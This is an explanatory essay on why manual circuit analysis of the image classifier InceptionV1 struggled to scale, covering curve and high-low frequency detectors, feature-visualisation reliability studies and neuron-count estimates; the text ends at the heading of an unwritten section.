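# Why manual circuit analysis of image classifiers could not scale

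## InceptionV1 and the attempt to understand it neuron by neuron

InceptionV1 is a neural network that classifies photographs. A team based mostly at Google built it in 2014, and under the name GoogLeNet it won that year's ImageNet challenge, a contest in which programs assign photographs to 1,000 categories. Between 2018 and 2021, a small group of researchers, mostly at the AI company OpenAI, tried to explain it by hand, neuron by neuron and in places weight by weight. They explained some parts very well but most of the network hardly at all. More people or better software might have made a full explanation possible, or something in the network itself may have prevented one.

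*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes a network that takes a colour image 224 pixels square, passes it through 22 layers of adjustable numbers, and gives a score to each category. The categories are fine enough to separate Siberian huskies from Eskimo dogs. The team trained the network on about 1.2 million labelled photographs. Given one crop of each new photograph, a single copy left the right category out of its five best guesses 10.07 per cent of the time. The competition entry averaged the results of seven copies over 144 crops of each photograph, which reduced the error to 6.67 per cent. The network is now old and small, but it can recognise what is in a photograph, and nobody programmed that ability by hand. Training adjusted the numbers to bring its guesses closer to the labels, but produced no explanation of how the finished numbers lead to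 those guesses.

*Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023) contrasts neural networks with ordinary software, where a programmer writes source code and a compiler turns it into machine instructions. Training a neural network goes straight from a goal to the machine instructions, with no source code in between. Chris Olah began the work on InceptionV1's weights in 2018, and the OpenAI group aimed to recover something like the missing source code.

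### Neurons and weights

An image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A neuron in the first layer has a small window onto those grids. It multiplies each number in the window by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. Then the window moves along and the same calculation happens again. This is a convolution, and for a neuron at position (x, y) it reads:

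output(x, y) = max(0, bias + Σ weight(c, i, j) × input(c, x + i, y + j))

The sum runs over every input grid c and every place (i, j) in the window. The weights do not depend on x or y, so a neuron that detects a vertical edge in the top left corner also detects one in the bottom right. Its outputs form a new grid, called a channel, and the next layer takes these channels as input just as the first layer takes the three colours.

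*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) sometimes uses "neuron" for a channel at a single position. In the later work on circuits, and from here on, a neuron (or "unit") is a whole channel, meaning one learned detector applied everywhere in the image. As *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) explains, the network evaluates each neuron hundreds of times per image, once for each overlapping patch. In a layer with a 28 by 28 grid, that makes 784 evaluations. One explanation covers them all because they share one set of weights, which made it conceivable to analyze the network by hand.

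Most of the network consists of nine blocks called Inception modules, which researchers label mixed3a to mixed5b. In each module, neurons with 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 windows process the same input in parallel, and the module stacks their outputs into one layer. The early modules represent textures and simple patterns. The middle modules represent features that many categories share, such as eyes, leaves and water, and the last module represents features close to the categories themselves.

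The weights between two neighbouring layers form a four-dimensional array, indexed by horizontal offset, vertical offset, input neuron and output neuron. To show how one neuron affects another in the next layer, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, fix the input and output neurons, which leaves a two-dimensional grid of 25 numbers for a 5×5 window. When the earlier neuron fires at a given offset, it excites the later one if the number there is positive and inhibits it if the number is negative.

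To save computation, InceptionV1 combines its many input channels into a few before applying its larger windows. The researchers usually multiply the weights of these two steps together and display the product, which ignores the step between them that sets negative values to zero. The grids in their diagrams are therefore often approximations. Across more layers, the approximation can fail. Voss and colleagues show a neuron that detects object boundaries, where one influence excites the neuron in some images and inhibits it in others. These effects cancel to almost nothing in the product of the weights.

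Neuroscientists who map a brain learn which cells connect, but not how strongly or in which direction. Anyone with a copy of InceptionV1 can read both from the network's weights, so the main difficulty is interpreting them.

### Features, circuits and two kinds of picture

One can interpret a grid of 25 weights only after learning what the neurons at both ends detect. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear. The network represents some features with a single neuron and others with a direction, which is a weighted combination of several neurons in a layer. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. The circuits the group studied were often small, with fewer than a dozen features.

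Olah conceded in his talk that he had no compelling definition of a feature. He had in mind a fundamental unit of the network's computation, whatever that turns out to be. He did not want to define features as properties that humans understand, because a network might represent something for which people have no concept. Without knowing what counts as a feature, a researcher cannot say how much of a network has been explained or whether the work is finished.

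To find out what a neuron detects, the group first relied on feature visualisation, which produces an image that makes the neuron fire as strongly as possible. A program starts with random noise, calculates how small changes to the image would affect the neuron's activity, adjusts the image slightly to increase that activity, and repeats. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 of these steps per image. Without further constraints, this produces a picture full of fine static that strongly activates the neuron but looks nothing like a photograph. So at every step the program also shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, tilts it by up to five degrees and rescales it slightly, so that only patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes build up.

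Everything in the finished picture is there because it made the neuron fire more, so the picture gives evidence about causes that photographs alone do not. But it shows one extreme case, which can mislead. For one neuron in mixed4a, the simple visualisation had two eyes and some downward curves, which reasonably suggested the top of a dog's head. When the researchers made the program produce several images that had to differ from one another, some had no eyes. Real photographs showed that the neuron responds mostly to the texture of fur. It also fired for a spoon with a texture and colour close enough to dog fur.

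Those photographs are dataset examples, which are real images or crops of images shown with how strongly each one activates the neuron. Researchers need to sample them across the whole range of strengths, because a neuron might respond strongly to one thing and weakly to something quite different. Dataset examples can also mislead, because the feature a neuron detects often appears in photographs alongside other things. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, found that many of the photographs that most strongly activate one of their curve-detecting neurons show clocks. Someone with only the photographs could easily have called it a clock detector, but the visualisation shows a curve and no clock.

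Olah and colleagues think the two kinds of picture together are already quite strong evidence of what a neuron detects. Software can also produce them easily, and the appendix to *Feature Visualization* displays a picture for every unit from the first Inception module to the last. But a person still had to look at the pictures, form a hypothesis and try to disprove it.

### Windows above wheels

One neuron in mixed4c detects cars. Its inputs include neurons in the previous layer that detect car windows, wheels and car bodies. The weights from the window neuron are excitatory at the top of their grid, and those from the wheel neuron are excitatory at the bottom. The car neuron therefore fires when there are windows above wheels, and because it is a convolution, it does so wherever the car is in the picture.

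This is about as good as an explanation of a neural network gets. It is short and based on the weights rather than on a guess about behaviour. It can also be refuted. Olah and colleagues hold that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change. Olah adds that there is no simpler account of the car detector than showing its inputs and where they must appear.

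However, this explanation assumes that the window neuron really detects windows. An audience member at Olah's talk seems to have pressed him on this, and he answered that one can examine the window neuron's inputs, then their inputs, and so on back to the pixels. He granted that this is a lot of work.

### The wager

Most research on explaining neural networks had looked for a simple account of a whole network's behaviour. Olah and colleagues instead asked what would happen if researchers spent "thousands of hours tracing through every neuron and its connections". The online journal Distill started a series for the results, called the Circuits thread, with short articles on single circuits or small groups of neurons and an open chat channel for anyone who wanted to join. According to the series introduction, InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, which is "on a scale that a group effort could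 attack". The plan was to go through the model one neuron at a time, trying to understand each neuron and its connections.

This had some basis in experience. By the time the essay appeared in March 2020, the group had already spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, and had come to believe that the typical neuron, or failing that some other direction in a layer, is understandable. They had expected the weights to be a mess but found a good deal of order in them. They also labelled their main claims speculative: that networks consist of meaningful features, that the weights between features form meaningful circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

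The weak point is the step from explaining individual circuits to explaining the whole network. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that a statement about a circuit is far smaller in scope than a statement about what a model does. They expected that, with enough effort, the large statements would break down into small ones. The car detector is no evidence for this, however well it is explained. Someone can know exactly how windows and wheels produce a car signal in mixed4c and still be unable to say why the network called a particular photograph a minivan, because that depends on everything else that fired and on all the later layers. To show that small explanations combine into larger ones, someone would have to explain a large connected part of the network and then predict its behaviour from the explanation.

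Cammarata and colleagues argue that if every neuron were meaningful and the connections formed meaningful circuits, there would be a path to reverse engineering networks completely, but they immediately acknowledge that not every neuron is meaningful. As early as 2017, *Feature Visualization* had shown a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars, and had concluded that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network. The project mostly went ahead with neurons anyway, in the hope that such cases would prove tractable. *Zoom In* acknowledges having "only scratched the surface" of a single model.

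### What it would mean to scale, and what could prevent it

"Hand analysis could not scale" can mean that nobody could finish analyzing InceptionV1, or that nobody could analyze much larger networks the same way. People confuse these two claims, which need different evidence. InceptionV1 has a fixed number of neurons, so a sufficiently patient team might analyze all of them and be no better placed to explain the next network. Large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, contain millions of neurons and probably far more features, as *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) points out. Conversely, a fast method might work on very large networks yet leave some part of every network unexplained, including InceptionV1.

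In his talk, Olah said he was optimistic about scalability but very worried about superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. He thought large networks might be manageable if their features fall into orderly families, or if AI systems take over part of the analysis. But superposition would undermine the analysis of a network of any size.

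His distinction suggests a way to sort the limits that the project ran into. Two kinds are contingent. The first comes from labour and tools, and more people or better software should overcome it without any change to the neurons or the method. The second comes from the decision to explain single neurons. More hours do not help with this kind, but explaining a different unit may. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, still studies the same 2014 network, but uses features from a sparse autoencoder instead of single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few active features from a larger set.

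A limit is fundamental if it follows from the network or the problem, and so remains for any analyst, with any tools and any choice of unit. The car detector hints at what such a limit might look like. If the shortest true account of a neuron is a display of its inputs and their positions, then the shortest true account of the whole network has some minimum length that no analyst can reduce. That minimum could be one page or many volumes, depending on the network.

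A limit is not fundamental just because it is hard to overcome. Olah complains that people treat explaining networks as either trivial or impossible, when it may just be very hard, like reverse engineering the Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system) with no prior knowledge of it. The fact that a limit has lasted until now is also weak evidence that it is fundamental, unless something about the network's structure explains why it should last.

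The case is harder to judge if only a machine can overcome the limit on labour. *Interpretability Dreams* compares automated analysis to the computer proof of the four colour theorem, which no human can follow. If an AI system explained all 10,000 neurons and their connections at a length no one could read, it would remove the limit on labour. But it is much less clear that the wager of 2020 would have been won, because the people who made it wanted to understand the network themselves.

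## What it took to explain one family of ten neurons

The group's most thorough explanation covers ten neurons in mixed3b, the second Inception module. Each one fires for curved lines and boundaries that have a radius of around 60 pixels and face a particular direction, and together the ten cover most directions. Chris Olah noticed in mid-2018 that they formed a family. Nick Cammarata, a colleague at OpenAI, then did much of the detailed work.

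Curve detectors made a good test case because they lie between the features other researchers accepted and those they doubted. Nearly everyone agreed that the first layer of an image classifier contains edge detectors, but many were sceptical about detectors for ears or faces. Curve detectors were also convenient to study because a program can draw whatever curves are needed, and only a few layers separate these neurons from the pixels, so a patient researcher can follow every connection back to the image.

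The statement that a neuron detects curves combines several claims. Curves themselves, rather than something that often appears alongside them, must make the neuron fire. It must fire for curves of many sizes, colours and textures, and it must not also detect something else. One photograph of a curve that activates the neuron does little to establish all this, so Olah and colleagues assembled seven kinds of evidence. None is specific to curves, and the researchers recommend the same toolkit for other neurons.

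### Pictures and photographs

The group began with feature visualisation. Every image they optimised for one of the ten neurons showed a curve, even when the program had to produce several different images. If a neuron responded equally to curves and fur, some of those images would probably have shown fur. The images also contained odd short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The researchers considered several explanations, including wheel spokes, the marks around a clock face, and a shortcut in the way the network builds its curve detectors. They had no clear favourite and left the lines unexplained.

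For the dataset examples, they concentrated on one neuron, 3b:379 (number 379 in layer 3b). Its average value is about −200 before negative values are set to zero, and it fires in only about 11 per cent of cases. The images that activate it most strongly contain clear curves in the expected direction. Weaker activations come from curves that are too flat or slightly turned. Values around zero come mostly from straight lines and images with no arc, and the most negative values come from curves that face more than 45 degrees away from the expected direction.

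Cammarata then labelled more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly each one had activated the neuron. He took a fixed number from each band of activation and sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and curves facing the wrong way. His labels matched the activations well, with curves at strong activations and the other labels clustered at weaker ones.

There is a complication, which is that strong activations are extremely rare. Most of the time 3b:379 does not fire, and when it does, it usually fires weakly. Because those weak and silent cases are so numerous, most of the images that count as curves seem to fall among them. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether a neuron is a curve detector if it hardly responds to most curves. The researchers blamed this partly on labelling errors, and argued that frequency is the wrong measure anyway, because a strong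 activation affects later layers more than a weak one. They therefore weighted each activation by its strength:

share due to curves = Σ a × p(a) × c(a) / Σ a × p(a)

Here a is the strength of the activation, p(a) is how often that strength occurs, and c(a) is the fraction of images at that strength labelled "curve" or "imperfect curve". By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the neuron's expected activation.

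The researchers attributed the other 45 per cent to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. They had some evidence for the labelling errors. Before negative values are set to zero, the neuron's value is a sum of weights times earlier activity, so it can be split exactly into each earlier neuron's contribution. The group turned these contributions into pictures, which showed a faint curve in many images without an obvious one. Cammarata had also looked at hundreds of curves, began to see after-images of them, and could no longer trust his eyes on the faint cases.

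This is plausible, but it does not show how much of the 45 per cent consists of faint curves. The pictures of the contributions are feature visualisations, and many of the contributing neurons are simpler curve and line detectors, so the pictures will tend to show a curve whatever in the photograph activated those neurons. Some of the remainder is probably straight edges and corners, which activate the neuron a little and which Cammarata's scheme counts as images with no curve. Some may also be a second stimulus. Olah and colleagues say that their seven arguments do not fully exclude one, but that it would have to be rare or weak.

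### Drawn curves and turned photographs

Photographs contain almost every kind of curve, but they come without measurements of radius or angle. So the group drew its own curves, varied them systematically, and recorded each neuron's response. The best of these simple drawings activated the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Colour made little difference, and neither did filling in the shape. The neurons responded to a wide range of radii, and even partly to straight edges, which are in effect curves of infinite radius.

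That last result raised the possibility that the neurons respond to any shape with the right orientation. To check, the researchers drew angles. A neuron fired when either arm of the angle lay along the direction of its curve, and fired most when the angle as a whole came closest to the curve. Each time they rounded the corner further, the response grew. Angles therefore seem to activate these neurons because they resemble curves.

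The drawings also showed that changes in angle or curvature too small for a person to notice could move a neuron's activation by several standard deviations. "Detects curves facing this way" is therefore a good description of what the neuron does over many images, but a poor guide to its exact response to any one of them. Anyone predicting the network's behaviour from such descriptions has to accept that error or describe the neurons in more detail.

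To test for joint tuning, the researchers rotated photographs that activate one of the neurons. As a photograph turned, that neuron's response fell along a bell-shaped curve and the next neuron in the family began to fire. This shows that the ten neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing, which would be a strange coincidence if their purposes were unrelated. The ten leave a few gaps in the orientations they cover. Neurons for double curves help fill some of these, and Gorton later used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors in the gaps, in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*.

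### How the network builds a curve

The first four kinds of evidence use only the neuron's inputs and outputs, while the fifth comes from its weights.

The main inputs to the curve detectors are line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the layer before. For example, one neuron in mixed3b detects an arch, like the top of a circle. A grid of 25 weights connects it to the early detector for the same arch shape. The positive weights in that grid form an arch, with small negative or zero weights around them, so a short piece of curve excites the neuron when it is tangent to the arch. The weights from the early detector for the opposite shape, a bowl, are negative at every point along the arch, so bowls inhibit the neuron. The weights from an early detector for an arch tilted slightly to one side are largest on the side of the arch that tilts the same way.

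The same scheme holds for the other directions, with the pattern of weights rotated to match. Much the same thing happens in earlier layers, where the network combines edge detectors into rudimentary lines, then into lines and early curves, and finally into full curves. Because each stage consists of rotated copies, someone who understands one copy mostly understands the rest, which cuts the work about fiftyfold.

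The weights also explain why early curve detectors respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees while those in mixed3b do not respond to them, as one would expect if opposing curves inhibit the mixed3b detectors. Olah and colleagues found no sign in the weights of a second cause of firing, but say they do not understand the role of many smaller weights. An explanation that leaves out the small weights could be nearly right or could be missing something important, and one cannot tell which from the large weights alone.

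The sixth kind of evidence is how later neurons use the curve detectors. In the next layer, the curve detectors feed neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces, and the weights combine them as one would expect for those shapes. This is reassuring only if the later neurons have been identified correctly, which is harder in deeper layers. One neuron in mixed4a looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, with puzzling responses at two other angles. Photographs suggested that it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle, so the group made what they admitted was a judgement call and described it as a detector of tilted circles.

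### Curve detectors written by hand

The last test was to build curve detectors without training. If the explanation is right, a person who knows it should be able to write down weights that work. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes the result, which Olah first built and Cammarata expanded. According to slides from an earlier talk by Olah, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, it has hundreds of neurons over five layers, and a small Python program fills in the weights. It has about 50,000 weights, a very small share of the whole network. Olah worked from the group's understanding of the algorithm and did not copy the trained weights.

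On drawn curves, the artificial neurons respond much as the natural ones do over a range of radii and directions. This is the strongest of the seven kinds of evidence because it can fail in a way the others cannot. A vague explanation can fit any number of photographs, but a programmer cannot use it to choose the value of a given weight.

The hand-written detectors could not handle the variety of colours and textures that the trained ones can. This variety is a substantial part of what makes curve detection difficult, since the edge of a cup against a patterned tablecloth is much harder to trace than a line drawing. The group understood the geometry of curve detection well enough to rebuild it, but had not captured everything that makes it work on real photographs. Some of the small weights that nobody could interpret may help the trained detectors handle colour and texture, in which case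 the explanation left out something important by omitting them.

Researchers can test an explanation of a circuit by rebuilding the circuit or by damaging it. Olah's slides give an example of damage from later in the network, where removing a neuron for right-facing animal heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals that face right. Removing a neuron takes much less work than rebuilding a circuit, but it confirms only that the neuron matters for right-facing animals, not that anyone knows how it works.

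### A week that became months

The researchers expected to spend about a week on the curve family. It took months, and they had to divide the results into three articles, covering how the neurons behave, how the network builds them, and how they compare with curve detectors in other models. They had worried at first that ten neurons were too narrow a subject for a paper, but by the end they thought a complete investigation would fill a book.

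The researchers acknowledged that spending months on one family might worry someone who hoped to explain a whole network. They replied that they had understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance, and had spent the months working out the details and developing techniques that would be useful for other neurons too. In their experience of families at various depths, the main function is usually clear from a feature visualisation and some dataset examples, which the OpenAI Microscope, a website for browsing the neurons of vision models, displays in seconds.

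The reply is right that nobody needs a book about every neuron. The first glance correctly labelled these neurons "curve detectors", but it took months of work to produce an account precise enough to write the weights by hand, and even that account missed how the neurons handle colour and texture. The stated aim was to reverse engineer the network, which needs something closer to that account than to a list of labels.

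The label was correct in this case, but curves are about the easiest feature to recognise in a picture, and people already knew about curve detectors in animal brains. A first glance might do much worse on a feature that nobody expects.

### A family nobody had guessed

While going through the early layers neuron by neuron, the group found fifteen neurons in mixed3a that fire when one side of their window contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) names them after spatial frequency, which is high where brightness changes over short distances and low where it changes gradually. The photographs that activate them typically show a sharp object against a blurred background, such as a hummingbird's head feathers or the metal grille of a microphone. The neurons also fire for the brushed casing of a music player next to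 its shiny screen, where the texture changes but there is no boundary between objects.

These neurons confused the researchers at first, but the same tools worked on them. Visualisations kept showing the contrast even when the program had to vary the images. Schubert and Voss drew test patterns that varied the contrast's direction and steepness, and found that each neuron fires for a limited range of directions and that the family covers the full circle.

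Schubert and Voss then found the mechanism in the weights. The neurons in the previous layer that connect most strongly to the detectors fall into two groups, one for fine textures and one for smooth areas, and the whole family uses the same two groups. To check that the groups were real, Schubert and Voss used matrix factorisation, which breaks a large table of weights into a few recurring patterns. It produced two patterns, and on test images one responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, mostly regardless of direction. Each detector responds to the first pattern on one side and the second on the other. One contributing neuron did not quite fit, because it had a spatial structure of its own that the detectors seemed to ignore.

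Later neurons use the family mainly to find where objects end. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the strongest connections to it, eight help to detect boundaries. These mostly respond the same way whichever side has the fine detail, which makes sense if their role is only to detect that something changes there.

So hand analysis can find features that researchers did not already have in mind. This answers one serious worry about the method, that people will find only the features they look for, such as curves and dog heads. Some evidence also suggests that the feature is not unique to artificial networks. Neuroscientists had suggested to the OpenAI group that high-low frequency detectors might exist in biology, and *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in mice. It describes neurons that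 respond to a fine texture anywhere in one part of their receptive field and to a fixed, smooth pattern in the other part.

Still, anyone can understand a short phrase like "detailed on one side, smooth on the other" once they hear it. A feature can therefore be unexpected yet simple, but this example doesn't help explain features that have no short description.

### When the pictures mislead

The work on both families relies heavily on feature visualisation, especially for the claim that a first glance is enough. Two experiments on InceptionV1 tested whether a person can learn from a visualisation how the neuron responds to ordinary photographs.

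In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people reference images for a neuron and asked which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. Participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with feature visualisations, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With photographs, they reached 92 per cent and answered faster. The test favoured photographs, because it is easier to match one photograph with another than with a synthetic image. The two new photographs also came from opposite ends of the neuron's activation range, which made the choice about as easy as it could be.

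The usual argument for visualisations is that they separate causes from mere correlates, as with the clocks and the curve. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a neuron, each with a square covering a different part, and chose the copy that still activated the neuron more. Without reference images, online participants got 60 per cent right, presumably because they could guess that the main object matters. Feature visualisations raised this to about 67 per cent, but ordinary photographs did just as well. The type of image also made little difference when two of the researchers took the test themselves.

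These are averages over neurons from many layers, and the participants could not run follow-up experiments. The visualisation did settle the question of the clocks. But the results suggest that people who glance at the pictures are fairly good at telling which photographs activate a neuron and rather poor at telling why.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, went further and asked whether the pictures could be completely wrong. They altered InceptionV1 so that a unit in the last layer responds to feathers in photographs while its visualisation shows a doughnut. The trick needs a small added classifier, E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for the kind of image that occurs during visualisation. If F is the original feather unit, D is a doughnut unit, and k is a number at least as large as either can reach, the new unit A is:

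B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. During visualisation, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D, the doughnut unit. The program that makes the picture never produces anything resembling a photograph, so A equals D the whole time it runs. Geirhos and colleagues did this to the entire last layer, and the network's accuracy on its first guess fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. Using a different method, they made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, nearly identical, with no loss of accuracy.

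The picture of the doughnut does make unit A fire, so the causal claim for feature visualisation is still true. But this example contradicts the further assumption that the input that activates a unit most strongly will resemble the inputs that activate it in normal use.

Geirhos and colleagues then looked for a similar split in the original InceptionV1, which nobody had tampered with. They made visualisations for the units of the last layer, each of which stands for a known category. In every earlier layer, they compared the activity caused by these visualisations with the activity caused by photographs of the same category. A score of 1 meant the two were as similar as for two photographs of the same category, and 0 meant they were as similar as for photographs of different categories. The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In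 the middle of the network, a visualisation of a cat caused activity no more like that of cat photographs than photographs of aeroplanes or pizza did.

This casts more doubt on visualisations of late units than on those of curve detectors. The curve detectors are in mixed3b, which has only a few layers beneath it, and the experiment did not test visualisations of such neurons. It therefore does not show that the pictures of curves were misleading, and the drawings, photographs and weights were all consistent with them.

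Geirhos and colleagues also proved that interpreting the pictures more carefully cannot remove the problem in general. Suppose someone knows which images activate a unit most and least, and the unit's value for each, and wants to predict its value for other images. If they always guess the midpoint between the two values, they will never be wrong by more than half the range between them. But for any other rule and any unit, there is another possible unit with the same two images and values on which the rule is wrong somewhere by at least half the range. The pictures therefore guarantee no improvement over the midpoint. This holds for neural networks, including ones trained to fit their data perfectly, and for functions that only rise or only fall. For convex functions, which are bowl-shaped, the guaranteed error is still a quarter of the range. The pictures are only certain to be enough in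 trivial cases, such as a straight line with a single input.

A proof of this kind is about the worst case, so it shows that a misleading unit could exist but not that training on photographs often produces one. It also assumes that the analyst has only the pictures, whereas the researchers who explained the curve detectors had other evidence. They used drawn curves to measure the neurons' responses between the two extremes, the information that the pictures lack according to the theorem, and they used the weights to show how the response comes about. Geirhos and colleagues say that visualisation is only guaranteed to be reliable when one already knows a lot about the network. Months of work had supplied that knowledge for the curve family, but it is absent for a neuron that someone has looked at for a few seconds. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to explore and not to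 confirm.

A later method, described in *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), does produce much better pictures. It adjusts the image to match the distribution of activity that real photographs cause in earlier layers, rather than to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible, and gives more weight to activity that contributes to that neuron. In tests on ResNet-50, a separate network, CLIP, correctly identified the category that each picture represents about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for real photographs and 7 per cent for pictures made with the 2017 technique. In a study with 58 people, participants also found the new pictures easier to interpret.

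That makes the pictures more legible, and since the method matches activity inside the network, it should also reduce the split that Geirhos and colleagues measured. However, the old technique could correct the mistake about the clocks because it used no photographs. For neurons inside the network, the new one starts from the patches of photographs that activate the neuron most. If those patches mostly show clocks, the weighting step has to remove the clock and keep the curve. Görgün and colleagues designed it to do this, but the picture is no longer independent of the photographs it is supposed to check. Geirhos and colleagues also argue that their proofs extend to explanations based on strongly activating photographs, so better pictures alone are unlikely to provide a guarantee.

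### What needed a person

Producing data took very little of the labour in the curve project. Software optimised the images, found the photographs, drew and rotated the curves, recorded the responses and displayed the weights. It can do all of this for any neuron in the network without anyone deciding what the neuron is for.

The analysis relied on people to interpret its results. Someone had to recognise the curve in the pictures and realise that angle and radius were the properties to vary. Cammarata had to label the photographs. To interpret the weights, the group had to identify the line and curve detectors in the earlier layers and then decide which connections to include in the explanation. Someone also had to write the program that set the weights of the artificial version.

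How well these methods carry over to other neurons depends on the feature. One line of code can draw a curve, but testing a dog-head detector in the same way requires a three-dimensional model of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues concede that such tests take a lot of effort for more abstract features, but they expect evidence from the weights to remain easy to use. As with the car detector, however, using that evidence requires first explaining the neurons that the weights come from.

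Some of the human work may not need experts. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference in how well people who knew about such networks and people who did not could predict a neuron's response. An organiser with enough money could therefore hire many non-experts to match pictures to neurons. However, the study's participants only had to choose between two photographs. They did not have to think of a hypothesis or work out what 25 weights in a grid were doing.

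## How many neurons there were and how much labour the whole network would need

The group usually put the size of InceptionV1 at about 10,000 neurons. That is a fair round number, but it depends on what one counts, and it is easy to imagine the network as much wider than it is. The design by Szegedy and colleagues fixes the number of channels in each layer, and each channel is one neuron:

| Layer | Positions in the image grid | Neurons |
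|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 112 × 112 | 64 |
| conv2d1 | 56 × 56 | 64 |
| conv2d2 | 56 × 56 | 192 |
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 |
| mixed4a | 14 × 14 | 512 |
| mixed4b | 14 × 14 | 512 |
| mixed4c | 14 × 14 | 512 |
| mixed4d | 14 × 14 | 528 |
| mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 832 |
| mixed5a | 7 × 7 | 832 |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 |

The first five layers, which the group called early vision, together have 1,056 neurons. The other seven have 4,752, for a total of 5,808. Only mixed5b has more than a thousand neurons, and most of the other layers have a few hundred.

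The larger figures come from counting a detector again at each position in the image. This gives 376,320 neurons in mixed3b and about 2.8 million across the twelve layers. The copies share their weights, so nobody needs to study them separately. In a 2021 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that this sharing can leave perhaps 10,000 times fewer neurons to study than in a comparable biological network. In InceptionV1 the reduction is that large only in the first layer, which has 12,544 positions. Over all twelve layers it is about 490-fold, which still makes the list short enough for a person to get through.

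Distill's introduction to the Circuits thread gives the figure of 10,000 without a breakdown. Adding the neurons that the table leaves out gives a total close to that. The Inception modules contain another 1,472 neurons in the narrow layers that combine channels before the larger windows, and the last layer has an output for each of the 1,000 categories, bringing the total to 8,280. During training, the network also had two small side classifiers, which the team discarded afterwards. These add 2,304 neurons, not counting their outputs, for a total of 10,584.

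The number of neurons that somebody had to explain was closer to 6,000 than 10,000. The outputs come with labels, and the group usually multiplied the weights through the narrow layers instead of interpreting the neurons there.

### Sorting the first 1,056

In 2020 the group published a survey of early vision in InceptionV1 that sorts each layer's neurons into families. They sorted the neurons by looking at their feature visualisations, dataset examples, and connections to the layers before and after. The survey grew out of Olah's attempt to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron in the network. The group compared the sorting to the story of Dmitri Mendeleev, who supposedly wrote the chemical elements on cards and rearranged them until a pattern appeared, well before anyone had a theory to explain it.

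The first layer contains mostly edge detectors and colour-contrast detectors, messier than those the group had seen in other networks. Many neurons in the second layer also detect edges, but they tolerate small shifts in position and fire whichever side is darker. In conv2d2, about a quarter of the neurons detect lines, and a single one detects a very small circle. By mixed3a there are detectors for triangles, eyes and black-and-white pictures. Nearly all of the black-and-white detector's large weights are negative and come from colour detectors, so any colour in the image suppresses it. Mixed3b adds detectors for the boundaries of objects and for fur that parts like the hair on someone's head.

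The group suspected that some of these families were real groupings in the network, but described others as categories of convenience or said it had little confidence in them. It wrote whole articles on curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, but gave many other neurons only a few minutes of cursory investigation. The group therefore showed that it could sort 1,056 neurons into families, but this required far less understanding than explaining each neuron would.

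The neurons in mixed3b were frustrating even to sort, because many have no simple description in terms of lines, colours and textures, yet do not detect any particular object. Some seem to be an early stage in detecting a part of an animal's body but still respond to many other things. A researcher with more time could measure these responses in more detail, but might only end up with a longer list of them.

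One layer later, in mixed4a, neurons can be hard to name even when their responses are fairly clear. *Curve Detectors* uses neuron 4a:406, which looked like a curve detector but turned out to respond to the rims of cups and pans, as an example of how subjective interpretation can be. In this layer the network moves from abstract shapes to everyday objects, which people usually think of as different kinds of thing.

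Drawing tilted ellipses with no cup around them would show whether the neuron still fires. If it does, two careful people with identical measurements could still give it different names, since the rim of a cup is a tilted circle. This hardly matters for one neuron, but it matters more when many people label thousands, because people use each label to explain the next layer and someone has to keep the vocabulary consistent.

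In a 2020 talk, Olah reported that the group understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80 per cent of those in early vision. That 80 per cent is about 845 neurons, which leaves about 2,150 understood neurons elsewhere. These make up about a quarter of the remaining neurons if the whole network has 10,000, or just under half if one counts only the layers in the table. "Quite well" presumably covers everything from a confident first glance to the months of work on curves. Coverage may have fallen in the later layers because the group concentrated on the early ones or because later neurons are harder to understand, and the totals fit both explanations.

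### What the whole network would cost

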